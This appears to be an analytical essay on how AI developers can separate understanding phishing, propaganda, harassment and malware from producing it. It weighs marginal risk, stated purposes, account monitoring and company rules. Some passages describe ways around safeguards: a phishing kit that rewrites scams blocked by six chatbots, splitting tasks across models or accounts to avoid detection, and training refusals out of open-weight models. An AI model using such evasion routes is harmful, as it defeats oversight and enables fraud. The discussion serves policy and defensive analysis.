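Malware analysts mostly need a model that can read malicious code. Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues built such models in *Beyond Raw Bytes*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. They filtered over ten million Windows program files down to just under two million, most of them malware. They pretrained models on the code by having them predict the next token or fill in missing ones, then trained them to distinguish malware from harmless programs, identify malware families and label what the malware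 does. Pretraining improved the results by 1.1% on average and by up to 28.6%.

The average gain is small, but the method matters here because a model would also learn to write malware by predicting its next token. A finished classifier, though, gives its users labels rather than programs, and a security company can keep it on its own computers. Even if defenders need models trained on malware, a public chatbot doesn't have to be one of them.

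Teachers rarely need new propaganda, because there are plenty of historical examples and most of the lesson is explaining how propaganda works. Researchers sometimes do need it. To measure how persuasive GPT-3's propaganda was, Goldstein and colleagues had to generate some.

A novelist may want a model to write a blackmail letter or a con artist's patter. The letter has to be frightening, but it doesn't need a real person's name or address, so the model can invent those details. Someone could later replace them with real ones, but almost anyone can write a threat without a model's help.

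Some security specialists attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they need working code to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, describe a general view in cybersecurity that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them.

### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that a model usually lacks the information it needs to prevent misuse. They write that "phishing emails are just regular emails". An email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, which the person requesting the email doesn't have to show the model. The only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails would therefore be to stop it from writing emails at all, which would also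 prevent honest uses such as marketing.

They make a similar argument about propaganda. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist by accurately summarising news stories, because he could add the misleading context himself. They cite social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

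The argument is strongest for a chatbot that writes one email and has no other information. Models increasingly carry out whole tasks, and one that finds the targets, copies a login page and sends the emails has enough information to recognise a phishing attack. However, a careful attacker can divide the work so that no single model handles all of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a few kinds of content, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception, then corrected themselves because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think that refusing to make any nude images can be a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

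One useful way to compare the five kinds of text is by how much honest work a blanket refusal would prevent. Refusing to write threats to named private individuals would prevent very little, while a model that refused to write urgent emails with links would be useless in many offices.

More generally, a model that can't identify the person asking can still follow a sensible policy towards everyone who might send the same request. Let *q* be the share of those people who would misuse the reply, *B* the benefit to each honest user and *H* the harm from each misuse. Complying does more good than harm if

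(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*, or equivalently *q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If each misuse does ten times as much harm as an honest use does good, the model should comply as long as fewer than one in 11 of the people asking would misuse the reply. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the limit is one in 1,001. The harm, *H*, should include only what the reply adds to the harm the person could have done anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. This added harm is close to zero for a generic password notice, because attackers already have good ones, but it could be very large for code that exploits an unknown flaw.

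### Clues to the purpose

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. The two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider refusal training useless. They disagree mostly about how often the model has enough information.

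A model can sometimes tell who is asking, because people say what they want the text for. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a question about the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius. The model should refuse if the person says they are buying explosives to build one, but do the calculation if they show no such intention. This rule is reasonable, but it only stops people who reveal their plans.

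A claim to have a good purpose is weaker evidence, because dishonest people can make it too. Suppose that 5% of the people who ask for a realistic phishing email are criminals, and that 80% of the honest people and 60% of the criminals mention staff training. Among those who mention it, the share of criminals is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 3.8%.

Saying that the text is for staff training barely changes the odds that the person asking is a criminal. If criminals learned that this claim worked and 95% of them made it, their share of the people making it would rise to 5.9%, and mentioning staff training would be slightly suspicious.

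Checking who the customer is could help much more. If 90% of the honest people passed a check and only 1% of the criminals did, about one in 1,700 of those who passed would be a criminal. A company could then let verified security firms generate phishing emails that it refuses to others. But a small charity that wants to train its ten employees may not bother to apply.

The company can also look for patterns across an account. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than judging one request at a time, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and investigators can compare them with past attacks. Suppose a suspicious feature appears in 10% of a phisher's requests and 5% of an honest user's. One request with the feature is weak evidence of phishing. But over 200 independent requests, the phisher would average 20 with the feature and the honest user 10, and an honest user would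 reach 20 less than 1% of the time.

This evidence usually arrives after the model has written some of the emails, so it helps limit an attack rather than prevent it. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts or companies, so that no single account or company has enough of them to reveal a pattern.

### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec leaves most fraud to these wider checks. OpenAI's usage policies, a separate set of rules for customers, forbid spamming and scamming. But OpenAI says such violations are hard for the model to prevent because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor make a very similar argument. The Spec covers the other kinds of text in more detail.

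| Text | The model may write | The model should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email or scam script | A message whose purpose is unclear, if no other rule forbids it | Anything that helps a user who reveals an illegal aim |
| Propaganda article | A persuasive political speech for a general audience | Political messages tailored to a person or group, and recruitment material for violent extremists |
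| Harassment message | A "roast" of the user, or other abuse on explicit instruction if no other rule forbids it | Taunts and slurs against protected groups |
| Malicious code | Probably an analysis of code that the user supplies | Probably code for an attack, under the rule against detailed steps for harmful acts |

The rules on extremist propaganda come closest to separating understanding propaganda from producing it. The model should refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join ISIS, even with a disclaimer. But it can explain how such pamphlets usually work and how to notice that someone is being drawn in. It can also quote a short piece of real propaganda for teaching if it labels the quotation and explains the harm.

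Whether ordinary political propaganda is allowed depends on its audience. The rule on targeting forbids a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but allows a persuasive speech for everyone. A fake news site that wrote for a general audience, as DC Weekly did, wouldn't break that rule. OpenAI's usage policies do forbid political campaigning and producing political messages at scale.

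The rule on abuse is the most permissive as written, although a harassing message can do harm with less help than the other texts. It allows gratuitous abuse only if the user explicitly asks for it and no other rule forbids it. A request for insults about a colleague's typing could therefore be acceptable, depending on what the user plans to do with them. A threat would usually be illegal, so the rule against helping with crime should cover it.

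OpenAI also tells its models to translate, summarise or correct text that users supply, even if it contains certain kinds of material the models shouldn't write themselves. The reasoning is that the user already has the text, so changing its form adds little risk. This works well for a moderator who needs an abusive post translated, but less well for scams, because translation let the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed reach victims whose languages they couldn't write.

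When a request is ambiguous, the model should assume good intentions. It should never ask about the user's purpose to decide whether to refuse, because someone with bad intentions could lie. OpenAI gives a similar reason for another rule, under which a user who asks the model to change his political views should get general arguments rather than ones tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the target.

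In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. In principle this could help a model connect a request for an urgent email with a week of earlier questions about one company's staff, though a phisher could avoid this by opening a new account.

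The earlier rules are probably still a good guide to the current ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One hard case is a request for a realistic phishing email from someone who claims to run staff training.

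Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution distinguishes direct harm from harm that occurs through someone else's free choice, which gives Claude a reason to be more careful with a finished scam than with a lesson about scams. This distinction doesn't settle how to handle a request for a phishing drill, because a criminal and a trainer ask for the same email. Askell and colleagues note that the constitution doesn't fully fit some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses, so a model for security work could have different rules.

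Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

### What misuse looks like

OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 suggest that much of the misuse looks like office work, such as editing status reports or writing code to manage social media accounts. ChatGPT refused to help with a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but in that case the user had stated the aim.

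Criminals also sell software that uses these chatbots. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported on a $6,000 phishing kit that works with commercial models, including Claude and ChatGPT. The kit's sellers didn't need to build their own model or find one without refusals. At the $0.03 per email that Czybik and colleagues paid, $6,000 would cover 200,000 personalised emails, so buyers are presumably paying for automation rather than text.

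A kit that works with six chatbots also makes monitoring harder. If one company closes the buyer's account, the buyer can switch to another chatbot, and each company may see only part of the campaign. Companies could share information about accounts they have closed, but they would have to protect the privacy of customers they had wrongly suspected.

### Three kinds of separation

A developer who wants to separate understanding harmful text from writing it has three options. The model could lack the capability to write such text, so that even determined prompting or further training gets nothing useful. It could have no default tendency to write such text, so that it rarely does unless someone asks. Or it could write the text for some people and refuse others, depending on context. The best choice depends on who uses the model and who controls it.

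| Party | What it needs most |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot users | No default tendency, and good explanations of suspicious messages |
| A company running a public chatbot | Refusal that depends on context, with monitoring of accounts |
| A company whose customers train its model further | No default tendency that survives harmless training |
| Security firms and researchers | The capability, after a check on who they are |
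| A developer publishing a model's weights | No capability, where this wouldn't remove too much else |

Potential victims would be safest if no model could write these texts, but they also benefit from drills and detectors that rely on this capability. For phishing, removing it from one model would do them more harm than good, because criminals could use other models or write the emails themselves, while honest users would lose a tool for writing email. For novel attack code, removing it may do more good than harm, since few criminals could write such code themselves.

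### When anyone can download the model

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the context a refusal could depend on. No company sees the account, checks the customer or controls the instructions that come before the conversation. The user can write a false history in which he is a verified security trainer. He can also train the refusals away. With SafeLM, this took only a few hundred examples.

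Some people use published models through a company that hosts them, and that company can still watch for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring every host, whether its models are open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This requirement wouldn't cover someone who runs a model on their own computer, and Olejnik found that small models on ordinary hardware can already write consistent political messages.

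Of the three results, only a missing capability could hold against a determined user once the weights are published. It is also the hardest to achieve for phishing, scams and propaganda, because they take the same skills as ordinary writing, so protection against these texts has to come mostly from outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. They acknowledge that outside defences often shift the burden from developers to everyone else.

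The ability to write attack code that depends on rare knowledge is the best candidate for removal before a model is released. Defenders who download the model would lose that ability too, but a developer can reduce the loss by training two versions, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer could publish the weaker version and keep the stronger one on its own servers for security firms whose identity it has checked.
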